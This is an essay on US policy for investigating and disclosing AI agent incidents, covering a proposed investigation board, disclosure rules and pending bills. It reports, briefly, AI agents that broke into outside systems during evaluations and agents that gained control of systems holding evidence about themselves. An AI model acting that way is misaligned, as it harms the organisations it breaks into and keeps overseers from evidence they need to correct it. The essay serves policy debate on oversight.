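People notice a plane crash, but two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed anything. Even an excellent board would have had nothing to investigate until Anthropic searched its transcripts. A public board therefore needs reporting rules, and probably a duty on developers to search their transcripts.

The evidence is also easier to alter than in aviation. Flight recorders are built to survive a crash, but OpenAI's agents had gained control of systems that held some of the evidence about them. An AI board would therefore need the power to order a developer to copy its logs and preserve the model within hours.

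Speed is another difficulty. Aircraft of the same design fly for decades, so a report that takes a year or more can still prevent many accidents. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. The board would need to publish factual reports and urgent warnings early, and explain the incident later.

The board would also need unusual staff and equipment. CyberScoop lists engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts among the staff of Markey's proposed board. They could reconstruct a break-in, but explaining a model's behaviour would require researchers who can run resampling experiments and study training data. Without a large computing budget, the board would depend on the developer to run its analysis, as METR did at OpenAI.

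The US has already tried a version of this for cybersecurity. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes the executive order that led to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had no subpoena power, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. CISA belongs to the same department, so the ROOT CAUSE board would need strong legal protection against similar dismissals. Markey's proposed fixed terms and Senate confirmation look safer.

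### Which proposals have taken effect

By early December 2026, the voluntary measures had advanced much further than the federal bills, none of which appears to have become law.

| Proposal | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's regular publication of findings | Promised in September, with a further set of cases published in October |
| OpenAI's disclosure deadlines | Introduced in September |
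| METR's two scales | In use by METR |
| Proposed contents of agent incident reports | Not a common standard, though published reports include some of the items |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Agreed voluntarily by six companies |
| Accredited security auditors | House bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act and AI Kill Switch Act | House bills |
| Markey's investigation board | Senate bill |
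| ROOT CAUSE Act | House bill |

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Congress will probably return to the subject. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). On 2 December, House Democrats signalled plans for investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026).

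### Whether compulsory disclosure would discourage candour

Opponents of compulsory publication can point to how much developers disclosed voluntarily. Platformer noted that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic told companies about break-ins they might never have discovered, and published a transcript that seriously weakened its own first explanation. A company that expected a lawsuit after every disclosure might have published less, or asked its lawyers to control the review.

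Developers that disclose incidents already risk public criticism. A letter to the Speaker of the House, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, criticised Anthropic for failing to detect its incidents for months. Members of Congress knew about the incidents only because Anthropic had searched for them and published the result.

Still, there is little evidence that the criticism made Anthropic less open, since it later disclosed a fourth incident and a series of lesser ones. There is also no documented case in 2026 of a developer abandoning safety tests for fear of having to report the results. Doing so would also put the business at risk. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that models going rogue are "an actual business risk", and a company that stops testing is more likely to learn of the problem from its customers.

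The evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure is stronger. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, and the German wiki and Google cases became public through the press. Even after announcing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI controlled when basic facts were released. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the attack's exact date, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing.

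The continuing investigation was a good reason for Brockman not to explain the agents' motives. Anthropic explained its models' motives within a week and later had to withdraw the explanation. But a continuing investigation is a poor reason to withhold dates from the public or to leave victims unwarned. A rule could require developers to notify victims and report dates, affected systems and immediate repairs within days, and give them months to explain why the model acted as it did.

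Barring all lawsuits over evaluation incidents would protect candour but harm victims. Aviation has a better compromise, in which victims can sue over an accident and use the facts in court, but not the investigation board's conclusions. Courts or regulators could also penalise developers more heavily for incidents they conceal than for those they promptly report, so that silence would no longer be the safest choice when a victim hasn't noticed the incident.

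Reports should also go to a body that can't punish the company. Moran's bill would send them to the Department of Commerce. CFO Dive reports that the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan sponsors, would let the same department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both, an engineer who filed a doubtful near miss would be reporting to the department that could suspend the company's most valuable product. The government needs the power to stop a dangerous model, but engineers would probably report more near misses if a body without that power read them first.
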